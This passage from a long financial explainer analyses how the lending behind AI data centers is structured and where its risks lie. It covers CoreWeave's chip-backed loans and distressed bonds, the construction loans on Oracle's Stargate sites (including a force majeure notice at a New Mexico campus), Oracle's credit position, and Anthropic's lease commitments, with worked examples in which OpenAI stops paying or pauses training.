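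DDTL 5.0, for $3.1 billion, closed in May. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it was the first loan of this type that banks sold to a wide group of investors, who can trade it afterwards. Its customers' names are blacked out too. Moody's rated it Ba2 and Fitch BB+, both junk ratings. DDTL 5.5, for $2.6 billion, got the same ratings in August. Its interest rate was SOFR plus 5.5 percentage points, and CoreWeave (2026) describes the customers behind it as a mixed group of AI, finance and technology companies.

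On 30 November, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG began selling a six-year, $4.3 billion loan tied to another Meta contract. The collateral is chips that CoreWeave is installing for Meta in Dalton, Georgia. The banks offered investors 3.25 points over a benchmark rate at a price between 98.5 and 99 cents on the dollar. After investors ordered more than $10 billion, the banks raised the loan to $4.35 billion and cut the margin to 3 points, with a price of 98.75 cents, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026), a Chinese market report.

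The spread on the DDTL 5.5 loan was 2.5 percentage points higher than on the new Meta loan, even though the same company runs the chips for both. The main differences are that the Meta loan is backed by one large, very profitable customer and that the customers behind DDTL 5.5 have shorter contracts.

### Why the bonds yield more than twice as much

While investors were competing to buy the Meta loan, CoreWeave's ordinary bonds were trading at distressed prices. Its $1.25 billion of bonds due in 2032 had sold for less than 75 cents on the dollar, at a yield of about 16.7%, NDTV Profit reported. The banks had first discussed a yield of 7% to 7.5% for the Meta loan.

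The bonds are unsecured debts of the parent company. Bondholders have no direct claim on the chips or on Meta's payments, and they depend on the money the subsidiaries pass to the parent after paying their own lenders. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difference.

Suppose CoreWeave has three subsidiaries. Each has chips and contracts worth $10 billion and a loan of $8 billion, and the parent owes bondholders $5 billion. The parent's stakes in the subsidiaries are worth $2 billion each, or $6 billion in total, so bondholders have a cushion of $1 billion. Then one subsidiary's customer stops paying, and that subsidiary's assets fall to $5 billion.

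- If the loan is non-recourse, its lenders get $5 billion and lose $3 billion. The parent has $4 billion left in the other two subsidiaries, and bondholders get 80 cents on the dollar.
- If the parent guaranteed the loan, its lenders can claim the missing $3 billion from the parent as well. They and the bondholders then have $8 billion of claims on $4 billion, so bondholders get 50 cents. The lenders lose only $1.5 billion.

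In both cases, the lenders to the other two subsidiaries lose nothing. CoreWeave's quarterly filing describes only DDTL 4.0 as non-recourse, which suggests that lenders on at least some of the earlier loans could also make claims on the parent.

CoreWeave has also added a lot of unsecured debt. On 31 March 2026 it owed about $6.3 billion on its senior notes and convertible notes (bonds that holders can exchange for shares). It then raised more than $10 billion of unsecured and convertible debt in the second quarter and about $4.2 billion of convertible notes in the third. That puts the total at over $20 billion, if it retired none in the meantime. Each new loan to a subsidiary leaves these creditors without a direct claim on another good contract.

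But a parent's problems can still hurt its subsidiary's lenders. Cape Fear Advisors argues that Meta's name on a loan can mislead, because under CoreWeave's filed contracts the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. A delay, for instance, can let a customer out of the contract. If the parent went bankrupt and could not keep the data center in Georgia running, Meta might justifiably stop paying, and the lenders on an investment-grade loan would have to find someone else to operate the chips.

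### Five-year debt on three-year contracts

The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs) ran at least until the debt came due. But DDTL 5.5 lasts about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), lenders are exposed if customers do not renew and CoreWeave cannot rent the capacity to others on similar terms.

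How much the lenders could lose depends on how quickly CoreWeave repays. The repayment schedule is not in its announcement, so this table uses three possible schedules. It assumes that CoreWeave draws all $2.6 billion on the first day, that every contract lasts exactly three years and that no customer renews.

| Repayment schedule | Debt left after three years |
|---|---|
| Equal yearly principal payments of $520 million | $1.04 billion |
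| Equal total payments each year, as on a mortgage, at 9.5% interest | $1.18 billion |
| No principal until the end | $2.6 billion |

The third schedule is unlikely for a loan secured by chips. Under the first schedule, CoreWeave would still owe 40% of the loan when its last customer left.

Selling the chips might cover that. Suppose the loan paid for 90% of the chips, which would put their original price at about $2.9 billion. If they lose 40% of their value each year, they will be worth about $620 million after three years, leaving lenders about $420 million short. If they lose 25% a year, they will be worth about $1.2 billion, enough to cover the debt. Lenders would break even if the chips lost about 29% a year.

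CoreWeave would probably try to rent the chips out again before anyone sold them. The loan agreement allows it to renew contracts or find new customers, subject to conditions. CoreWeave owes about $620 million in debt payments in the fourth year, including interest at 9.5%. If the first contracts brought in $900 million a year after running costs, new contracts could bring in 31% less and still cover those payments.

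The problem could be worse if the contracts vary in length around the three-year average. If half of them ran for two years and half for four, CoreWeave would lose half of its income after two years, when it would still owe $1.56 billion on the first schedule.

CoreWeave says that customers often pay more for shorter contracts and that lenders' willingness to take this risk reflects their confidence in long-term demand for chips. The rental market has supported that confidence so far. Gulf News reports that rental prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips, Ampere and Hopper, rose 30% to 50% in the third quarter of 2026. But CoreWeave says it could sell all of its capacity in the current market. Most of the contracts behind DDTL 5.5 will expire around 2029, when chips may be much less scarce. If several labs had paused by then, finding new customers would be even harder.

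### The sell-off of October and November 2026

CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels in mid-October, with some yielding about 15% to 16%. The price of five-year credit default swaps on its debt rose to about 1,200 basis points, nearly four times Oracle's record. With the same assumed loss of 60%, that price implies about a 20% chance of default each year, or about two in three over five years. The New York Times report carried by The Business Times gave a similar figure of more than 60%.

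CoreWeave's shares fell about 42% in the month before its results on 10 November. They rose nearly 20% the next morning, after the company beat forecasts, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). On 25 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose by a record amount, and its 9% bonds due in 2031 fell to a record low, with a yield of 18%. By then credit default swaps implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave's banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*.

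The delayed-draw loans were trading at around face value at the same time. Investors were selling debt that depended on CoreWeave as a whole, but were much less worried about debt backed by specific contracts and chips.

They gave several reasons for selling:

- **Debt and interest rates.** CoreWeave was borrowing heavily while rates were rising, to pay for chips, land and energy that earn little until a customer uses them.
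- **Future demand.** Some investors doubted that Microsoft and Meta, which build their own data centers, would still need CoreWeave once their contracts ended. They also worried that its data centers would be out of date by then.
- **Low returns.** Jim Chanos, an investor who bets against companies' shares, put CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2% to 3%. A company that earns 3% on borrowed money and pays 7% or more for it loses money on every dollar, unless its margins improve.

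CoreWeave had not missed a payment. But it planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment in 2026, on revenue of about $13 billion, so the immediate danger was that it might be unable to raise new money at a price it could afford.

### CoreWeave's answer and Nvidia's promise

CoreWeave rejected the comparison with WeWork. "The complexity of our financing reflects discipline," a spokesperson, Lia Davis, told The New York Times. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, said on 10 November that CoreWeave invests after customers sign contracts. He expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months.

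The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and expected the parent to raise less than $5 billion of debt over that period. Intrator told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of the spending in 2027.

This plan deals with the most urgent problem, since CoreWeave would not have to sell bonds at 16%. But customers who prepay will pay less later. At the end of March, CoreWeave had already received about $7.5 billion for services that it had not yet provided. As it provides them, it will report revenue without receiving any new cash, and it will still have loans to repay. Lenders allow for this by subtracting upfront payments when they measure a contract's value, according to loan terms quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

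Nvidia supplies most of CoreWeave's chips and is one of its largest investors. It has also agreed to buy capacity in CoreWeave's data centers that other customers do not take, which directly affects lenders' risk. CoreWeave disclosed this order, initially worth $6.3 billion, in September 2025. Nvidia's obligation lasts until April 2032, subject to conditions.

For example, if CoreWeave built capacity worth $500 million a year in rent but sold only $400 million of it, Nvidia might have to pay for the remaining $100 million. That would help if one customer declined to renew, but much less if demand for AI computing fell everywhere, because Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment is about 5% of CoreWeave's backlog. Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips then, although it could afford the full amount far more easily than CoreWeave could.

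### If OpenAI alone stops paying

OpenAI's two commitments come to about $3.2 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. CoreWeave expects its annual revenue rate to reach $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026. At the third quarter's margin of 62%, that revenue would leave about $12.7 billion a year for interest and principal.

Interest at the rate expected for the fourth quarter would take about $4.4 billion. As of March 2026, about $5.7 billion of principal was due in 2027, and the figure is probably higher now. After both payments, CoreWeave would have about $2.6 billion left. If OpenAI stopped paying, nobody else rented the chips and running costs stayed the same, CoreWeave would be about $600 million short. By this rough estimate, which leaves out prepayments and the cost of new equipment, losing one customer of OpenAI's size could use up CoreWeave's whole margin.

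Losses would probably reach investors in this order:

1. **Shareholders.** The shares would fall at once. The subsidiaries that serve OpenAI would stop sending cash to the parent, and the cash trap in DDTL 3.0 might cut this off even before a missed payment.
2. **Holders of unsecured bonds.** The parent would have less cash for their interest, and lenders on older loans might claim part of what was left. Landlords would also still want their rent.
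3. **Lenders whose loans depend on OpenAI's contracts.** These include DDTL 3.0 and, if the press reports are right, part of DDTL 2.1. They have the chips as collateral, so they lose money only if CoreWeave cannot rent or sell the chips for enough.
4. **Lenders on the Meta-backed loans.** Meta's payments would continue, so these lenders would lose money only if CoreWeave became unable to run the data centers.

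If OpenAI were the only lab to stop paying, lenders would have a good chance of full repayment. CoreWeave's chips were in short supply in late 2026, and another customer might take OpenAI's share at a similar price. Nvidia might also have to buy some of the capacity, if its promise to buy unsold capacity covers abandoned contracts. Shareholders and bondholders could still lose money, because CoreWeave has little cash to cover even a few months without OpenAI's rent.

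### If OpenAI only stops training

Unless its contracts contain an exception for pauses, OpenAI would keep paying CoreWeave during a training pause, and CoreWeave's lenders would all still be paid on time. The timing of the loans also helps lenders, since DDTL 3.0 comes due in August 2030, two months before OpenAI's first commitment ends, and DDTL 2.1 comes due two months before the second.

CoreWeave's shares and bonds could fall even if OpenAI paid every bill on time. Investors value the company on the assumption that it will find customers for the 2.9 gigawatts of power it has contracted for but does not yet use. If OpenAI paused long enough to stop ordering new capacity, CoreWeave would have to find other customers for space it had already agreed to lease, while its own borrowing was very expensive. Shareholders and bondholders would bear that risk first.

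## The Stargate sites: OpenAI's capacity on Oracle's credit

OpenAI has promised far more money to Oracle than to CoreWeave. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reported at $300 billion, is part of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and others to build AI data centers in the US. Oracle rents the buildings from developers, who pay for construction mostly with bank loans. The banks lent because Oracle promised to pay the rent, so they depend first on Oracle's credit, and OpenAI's credit matters mainly through its effect on Oracle.

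### From OpenAI's payments to the banks

At each site, Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years or more and installs the chips itself. OpenAI pays Oracle to use the chips, and Oracle pays rent to the developer's SPV, which repays the banks.

The loans do not appear on Oracle's balance sheet, according to *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. They don't appear on OpenAI's either. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy to the Financial Times as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" The Financial Times report, reprinted by The Irish Times as *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*, estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI's partners would soon owe almost $100 billion in debt tied to the lab.

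The construction loans make up most of that sum.

| Site | Developer | Loans | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | $9.6 billion | JPMorgan |
| Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | $38 billion | More than 50, led by JPMorgan and MUFG |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Stack Infrastructure, owned by Blue Owl | $18 billion | About 20, mostly Japanese banks |

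The total is about $66 billion, and almost all of it depends on one tenant paying its rent.

### Abilene

*The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, a newsletter post by Siegler, collects the early reports on Abilene. JPMorgan made two loans totaling $9.6 billion, and Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash. The money paid for eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of power. Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion more on roughly 400,000 Nvidia chips for them.

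JPMorgan's loan is non-recourse to Blue Owl and Crusoe. If Oracle stopped paying rent, the bank would take the land and the data center, and the owners would lose their $5 billion. Since the owners paid for about a third of the project, its value could fall by about a third before JPMorgan lost money, if the SPV had not yet repaid any of the loan. The bank would not get the chips, which Oracle bought separately. Its collateral therefore excludes the fastest-aging part of the data center, but a new tenant would have to bring tens of billions of dollars' worth of its own equipment.

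The Financial Times and The Information, as quoted by Siegler, put Oracle's lease at 15 years in May 2025, but the Financial Times put it at 17 years in November. The later figure is more likely to be current, although the newspaper did not explain the change. The difference matters little to the bank. If the SPV repaid $9.6 billion at 6.5% interest (an invented rate) in equal yearly installments over the whole lease, it would pay about $1.02 billion a year for 15 years or $950 million a year for 17.

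Elon Musk's lab, xAI, planned to use the Abilene site but withdrew in 2024, and Microsoft then declined the lease, according to Siegler. OpenAI took their place. In November 2026 Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" and said that OpenAI had trained its Astra model there. The developers had expected to finish by mid-2026.

The campus also has other lenders. In October 2025, Lancium, the company developing the wider site, arranged a $350 million loan and a $250 million letter of credit, both due in September 2029, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), an article in a project finance trade magazine.

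### Banks that could not take any more Oracle

The $38 billion for Vantage's two campuses was among the largest project finance deals ever. In a deal of this size, a few banks promise the whole sum and then *syndicate* the loan, selling pieces of it to other lenders. JPMorgan and MUFG, which arranged the Vantage deal, struggled for months to do this, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which summarizes a Financial Times report from the spring of 2026. Some banks tried to sell their pieces at a discount to investors outside banking.

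Vantage gave a more positive account, telling the Journal that it had largely syndicated the loans in the last quarter of 2025, that more than 50 lenders had joined, and that all the arranging banks had sold as much as they needed to. Both accounts could be right if the banks eventually sold enough but took longer and accepted lower prices than they had hoped.

The banks' difficulty came largely from *counterparty limits*. A bank caps how much it can lose if any one company fails, and loans to SPVs whose only tenant is that company count toward the cap.

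Suppose a bank caps its exposure to Oracle at $5 billion. It has lent $1 billion toward Abilene, $2 billion toward the Vantage campuses, $1 billion toward New Mexico and $800 million to Oracle directly, which leaves $200 million. If a developer asks for $1 billion for another building with Oracle as the tenant, the bank has to refuse, even if it is sure that Oracle will pay.

A bank at its limit can sell some of its loans or arrange a *significant risk transfer*, in which it keeps the loans but pays other investors to bear part of any loss. For example, a bank with $2 billion of a loan might pay a credit fund a yearly fee to cover the first $200 million of losses on it. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers risk transfers on data center loans riskier than ordinary ones because there are only a few operators, the loans are very large, and construction can fail or run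 far over budget.

Short loans add to the risk. PFI reported that the Vantage loans could run for up to six years, at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR. Oracle's leases last much longer, so the SPVs will probably have to find new lenders around 2031, and those lenders may be close to their own limits on exposure to Oracle. A smaller project in North Dakota shows how a long lease can help with refinancing. Its developer, Applied Digital, sold $2.15 billion of five-year bonds in March 2026 against a 15-year lease with an Oracle subsidiary. Fitch judged that 15 years of rent could repay the whole debt. Whoever refinances the bonds when they come due should still have about ten years of rent ahead.

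### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In early 2026 Crusoe wanted to add 800 megawatts at Abilene, bringing the campus to 2 gigawatts. Lenders balked at financing the expansion with Oracle as the tenant, people familiar with the matter told the Journal, and Crusoe leased it to Microsoft instead. Microsoft has a much stronger credit rating, and banks that had no room for more Oracle debt could still lend against a Microsoft lease.

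Financing was probably not the only reason. According to PFI, Bloomberg reported in March that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion partly because OpenAI's needs had changed, and Meta was considering the space at that stage. At this one site, OpenAI acted as it would in a spending halt, and Crusoe found another tenant within weeks. That is encouraging for lenders, but data centers were in severe shortage and only one lab was holding back.

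Related Digital, which is building a campus for Oracle in Michigan, also changed its plans. It chose Bank of America to lead its financing partly because that bank had less exposure to Oracle than others. After seeing how slowly banks were absorbing construction loans, it also decided to sell bonds, and Pimco was set to buy a large share. According to the Journal, lenders became more comfortable with Oracle after it said it would raise about $50 billion from stock and bonds to cover its needs for 2026.

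### Project Jupiter

The New Mexico campus is the largest of these sites and has had the most trouble. Oracle leases it for OpenAI, with 2.45 gigawatts of power planned for 2028. An SPV owned entirely by Blue Owl borrowed the $18 billion, and Blue Owl has put in about $3 billion. If those sums cover the whole cost, the banks are funding about 86% of it. A 14% fall in the project's value would wipe out the owner's share, compared with a fall of about a third at Abilene.

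The campus is supposed to generate its own electricity with natural gas fuel cells, which need a pipeline to supply them. The New Mexico State Land Office denied permits for the pipeline, which delayed it by nearly six months to February 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Opponents have also brought legal challenges over its water and air-quality permits. The state's incoming governor promised during the campaign to pause large data center projects, according to HeadTopics' *オラクルのCDS過去最高、OpenAI依存と電力不足で財務リスク顕在化*, a Japanese summary of a Business Insider article.

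### The force majeure notice of September 2026

A *force majeure* clause excuses or postpones a party's duties when an event outside its control interferes with them. For example, a builder whose site floods might get three extra months to finish without paying a penalty.

On 24 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent Blue Owl's unit a force majeure notice about Project Jupiter, seeking relief from the consequences of possible delays in getting power to the site. Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays* reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the contract made Oracle itself responsible for securing the power.

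Oracle wanted to put off the start of full rent, because a campus without electricity would earn nothing from OpenAI. It did not try to leave the lease, which the same person said it could not terminate "under any circumstances". People familiar with the notice told Bloomberg that if both sides agreed a force majeure event had happened, Oracle could delay rent for three years once payments came due. It would still have to cover other costs in the meantime and pay for the full term of the lease afterwards.

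A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that the project was running a year behind, while Oracle said on the same day that it was on schedule. An Oracle spokesperson added that such notices are common in large developments and do not by themselves mean there will be a delay. The contract may allow a longer postponement than Oracle expects to need.

Blue Owl said that the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project and that it remained "fully aligned" with Oracle. It stood to lose fairly little from a delay. According to Reuters' source, it earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects about 11% once the campus is finished. On $3 billion, that is $270 million a year during development and about $330 million a year afterward. A one-year delay would postpone about $60 million of income, and a three-year delay about $180 million. Blue Owl would still collect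 the higher rent for the original number of years, starting later.

The banks had more at stake. The notice did not put the $18 billion loan in default, and Reuters' source said Oracle was responsible for the debt costs. If Oracle has to keep paying them during a delay, the banks should still receive their interest. But the debt fell below 90 cents on the dollar, and by October it had entered "stressed territory", according to Mint's summary of a Financial Times report.

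A delay can also make a loan harder to refinance. Suppose an SPV takes out a six-year construction loan in 2025 and expects its tenant to start paying full rent in 2028. It plans to replace the loan with long-term bonds in 2029, after a year of rent payments. If the rent starts three years late, in 2031, the loan comes due just as the tenant moves in. The SPV must then persuade new lenders to refinance a building with no record of rent payments, or ask its existing lenders for more time.

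Bankers and investors told Reuters that they were studying the case to learn who pays when a project runs late for reasons outside the parties' control. It had also come up in talks over other financings, including one for a campus that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Ohio. Rajat Rana, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, said that data center contracts had become "massively different" since January. Lawyers told Reuters that more of them now included force majeure clauses.

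A lease that the tenant cannot cancel may still let the tenant postpone rent, so a lender needs to know which events allow that, for how long, and who pays the interest in the meantime. Whether a government order to stop training AI models would be such an event depends on the wording of each contract. A customer's failure to pay usually isn't one, so Oracle probably could not postpone its rent because OpenAI had stopped paying.

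### What Oracle owes

Oracle is an old and profitable software company that has borrowed heavily to become a cloud company. It had $125.3 billion of notes and other borrowings and about $36.4 billion of cash on 31 August 2026, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. Its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026 was $67 billion. In early November it sold about $10 billion of stock and another $10 billion of bonds. The bonds took its borrowings to about $135 billion.

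Those figures leave out most of the rent for Oracle's data centers. By the end of August, Oracle had signed $288 billion of leases that had not yet appeared on its balance sheet, according to *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), a German article on its bonds. The total was $248 billion in November 2025. Nearly all of those leases were for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Oracle's filing from that time, quoted in TechRadar.

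Rating agencies still consider Oracle investment grade. *Oracle Anleihen* (2026), another German article, gives the ratings as of November:

| Agency | Rating | Outlook | Steps above junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | Stable | 1 |
| Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | 2 |
| Fitch | BBB | Stable | 2 |

S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July. It expected Oracle to spend almost $42 billion more than its operations would bring in during the fiscal year to May 2027, and it put the company's debt at about 4.5 times its operating earnings. If S&P cuts the rating again, some funds that can hold only investment-grade bonds may have to sell their Oracle bonds.

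Bond buyers already charge Oracle roughly what they charge junk-rated companies. The November bonds pay between 7% and 8.65%, and the longest yielded 3.35 percentage points more than US government bonds. Investors ordered $38 billion of the bonds, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on the new bonds.

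The price of a credit default swap on Oracle kept rising after its October record. It was about 356 basis points on 25 November, up from less than 80 a year earlier, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. It reached 371 on 30 November, compared with about 200 in the 2008 financial crisis. With the same assumed loss of 60%, that price implies about a 6.2% chance of default a year, or about 27% over five years, compared with more than 70% for CoreWeave.

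### Oracle's plan to stop borrowing

At an investor meeting on 28 October, Oracle (2026) promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money from the capital markets through fiscal 2030, excluding refinancing. It raised the whole amount the following week. It expects to bring in more cash than it spends from the second half of fiscal 2028, with a surplus of more than $30 billion a year by fiscal 2029. On 23 November it announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI.

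There are some reasons for doubt. In February, credit analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that Oracle would need $100 billion or more for 2027 and the first half of 2028, on top of what it was raising for 2026. In June, Oracle said it would take on no more debt in calendar 2026, but it sold bonds in November. According to a December article in the *Oracle Anleihen* series, analysts expect free cash flow (what is left after capital spending) of about $17.5 billion in fiscal 2029, a little over half of Oracle's target.

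Oracle plans to close the gap with customers' prepayments, chips that customers supply themselves, and vendor financing, in which suppliers let it pay later. Vendor financing is also debt, and Oracle counts it that way in its target for debt relative to earnings. If a chip maker delivered $5 billion of chips and let Oracle pay over three years, Oracle would owe $5 billion more without selling any bonds. So the promise limits how much Oracle sells to investors, but its total debt could still grow.

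The plan depends heavily on OpenAI. Oracle's backlog of contracted revenue was $664 billion at the end of August, and OpenAI accounts for about half of it. If the $300 billion contract ran for five years, it would average $60 billion a year, close to Oracle's entire revenue in fiscal 2026.

### If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle

If OpenAI paused training, some of Abilene's chips would sit idle but Oracle's income would not fall. A halt in OpenAI's payments would immediately cut off a large part of that income, and Oracle would still owe rent at every site because its leases do not depend on whether OpenAI pays. The banks would keep getting paid for as long as Oracle could find the money.

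Oracle has other income to draw on. Oracle (2026) reported revenue of $19.3 billion for the quarter to August 2026. Its growth rates imply that about $7.4 billion of that came from cloud infrastructure, the business that serves OpenAI. The other $12 billion or so came mostly from databases, business software and services, which bring in about $48 billion a year.

This rough estimate of what Oracle could afford assumes that its older business has the same adjusted operating margin as the whole company had in fiscal 2026, about 43%. That business would then earn about $20 billion a year. Interest on $135 billion of debt, at an assumed 6%, would cost about $8 billion a year. The $288 billion of new leases would cost about $17 billion a year if they all ran for 17 years. The table assumes that all those leases have begun. In the first case, OpenAI's half of the space earns nothing and other customers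 cover the rent on the rest. In the second, the other customers have left too.

| Billions of dollars a year | Half of the space earns nothing | All of it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the older business | 20 | 20 |
| Interest | −8 | −8 |
| Rent that no customer covers | −8.5 | −17 |
| Left over | 3.5 | −5 |

In the first case, Oracle could just about pay its landlords. In the second, its cash would fall by about $5 billion a year. Both estimates are probably too optimistic because they leave out tax, dividends, older leases, maturing debt and payments for chips.

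Construction spending would be a more urgent problem than rent. Oracle planned to invest $90 billion to $95 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027. Without OpenAI's payments, it would have to cut that spending quickly, and the cuts would fall on unfinished sites. It would also try to rent its existing chips to other customers, as CoreWeave would. OpenAI would owe Oracle damages, but Oracle would have to compete with OpenAI's other suppliers to collect them.

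The site lenders would be in different positions:

- **Abilene.** JPMorgan has a working campus, owners who paid for about a third of it, and evidence from the expansion that Microsoft wants space there. It would probably recover most or all of its loan if one lab failed.
- **The Vantage campuses.** At Shackelford, Oracle expected to start receiving Nvidia's new chips in late 2026. If Oracle stopped installing them, the lenders would have buildings that were ready or nearly ready but had no equipment, and loans that might come due around 2031.
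- **Project Jupiter.** The lenders here could lose the most. They are paying for most of the cost of a campus that may have no power until after 2028, and another tenant would have the same trouble with the pipeline and the permits.

These losses would arise only if Oracle stopped paying rent. Before that happened, S&P would probably lower Oracle's rating to junk, Oracle's bonds would fall in price, and refinancing would become much harder for every SPV that depended on an Oracle lease. Banks near their limits on exposure to Oracle would have little room to help.

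If Oracle went bankrupt, even a lease it could not otherwise cancel would give the banks limited protection, because US bankruptcy law lets a company give up leases it no longer wants and caps what its landlords can claim for the lost rent. The banks would then depend mainly on the sites for repayment. JPMorgan would have a finished campus to offer a new tenant, but the banks behind Project Jupiter might have to put in more money before they had anything to rent out.

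## Anthropic's chip leases and data center loans

The banks behind the Stargate sites rely first on Oracle, which stands between them and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed several very large leases itself. Its lenders rely directly on the lab for payment, and then on a supplier that has promised to cover part of any loss. They can also read the lab's accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, dated 26 October and amended on 2 and 10 November.

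### $237 billion of cash and $900 billion of promises

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic said a main reason was the $5 billion of computing capacity it secured under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multiyear ones.

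Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. These became more valuable as Anthropic did.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September. The share sale in November added about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six business partners, including Broadcom, Alphabet and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Together, these come to roughly $237 billion before fees.

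Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and the last payments run to 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under arrangements that don't set a fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

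### Contracts it can leave and contracts it can't

An earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of expected spending with six partners. Anthropic told investors that about 80% of that spending was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the draft, gives the terms for each partner.

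| Supplier | Spending | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not, unless there is a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion to July 2033 | No, and it pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion to April 2036 | No, on similar terms to Google's |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely yes, on 90 days' notice |
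| Microsoft | $31.4 billion to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract and does not fix it |

The sixth partner, the chip maker AMD, expected that it would supply more than $20 billion of capacity. The four contracts that Anthropic cannot easily leave total about $414 billion, which accounts for the 80%.

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon sets a minimum total of $110 billion over ten years, which averages about $920 million a month, but it doesn't set a monthly bill. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the remaining $30 billion. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract.

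Under an agreement of May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the first possible exit is in 2027. If Anthropic gave notice, a lender to SpaceX relying on this contract could count on about $3.75 billion more of the deal's nearly $45 billion. By October the two companies had signed further agreements, taking the possible total to $120.5 billion.

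### What slower growth would trigger

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" and that it might need more financing "sooner than expected". Some of the company's financing agreements also become more expensive, or stop providing money, if progress is slow.

The largest is with Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can pay some of its quarterly lease bills with convertible notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarizes a Fortune report, the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest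 on the full $42 billion. Each $100 million of notes could also convert into about $118 million of shares, at the expense of the other shareholders.

Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion installments that depend on Anthropic reaching computing capacity milestones. Google and AMD also tie part of their funding to leases or to the installation of their equipment. A training pause would not affect this money directly, but if Anthropic used the pause to slow the installation of new chips, it might receive the money later or not at all.

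Anthropic's own bank borrowing is small by comparison. It arranged to expand its revolving credit facility, a loan that a company can draw, repay and draw again, to $15 billion before the share sale. At the end of September it had about $14.8 billion of unused bank credit. Facilities like this usually have covenants, such as a minimum cash balance or a cap on debt. If Anthropic broke one, the banks could refuse to lend, but they would have almost no debt to call in while the credit stayed unused. The breach would matter more if a cross-default clause made it a default on the leases too.

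This reliance on debt is also a risk for Anthropic, which warned that it might not get all its contracted capacity if its partners could not borrow enough to buy the chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, another Reuters report.

### The June vehicle

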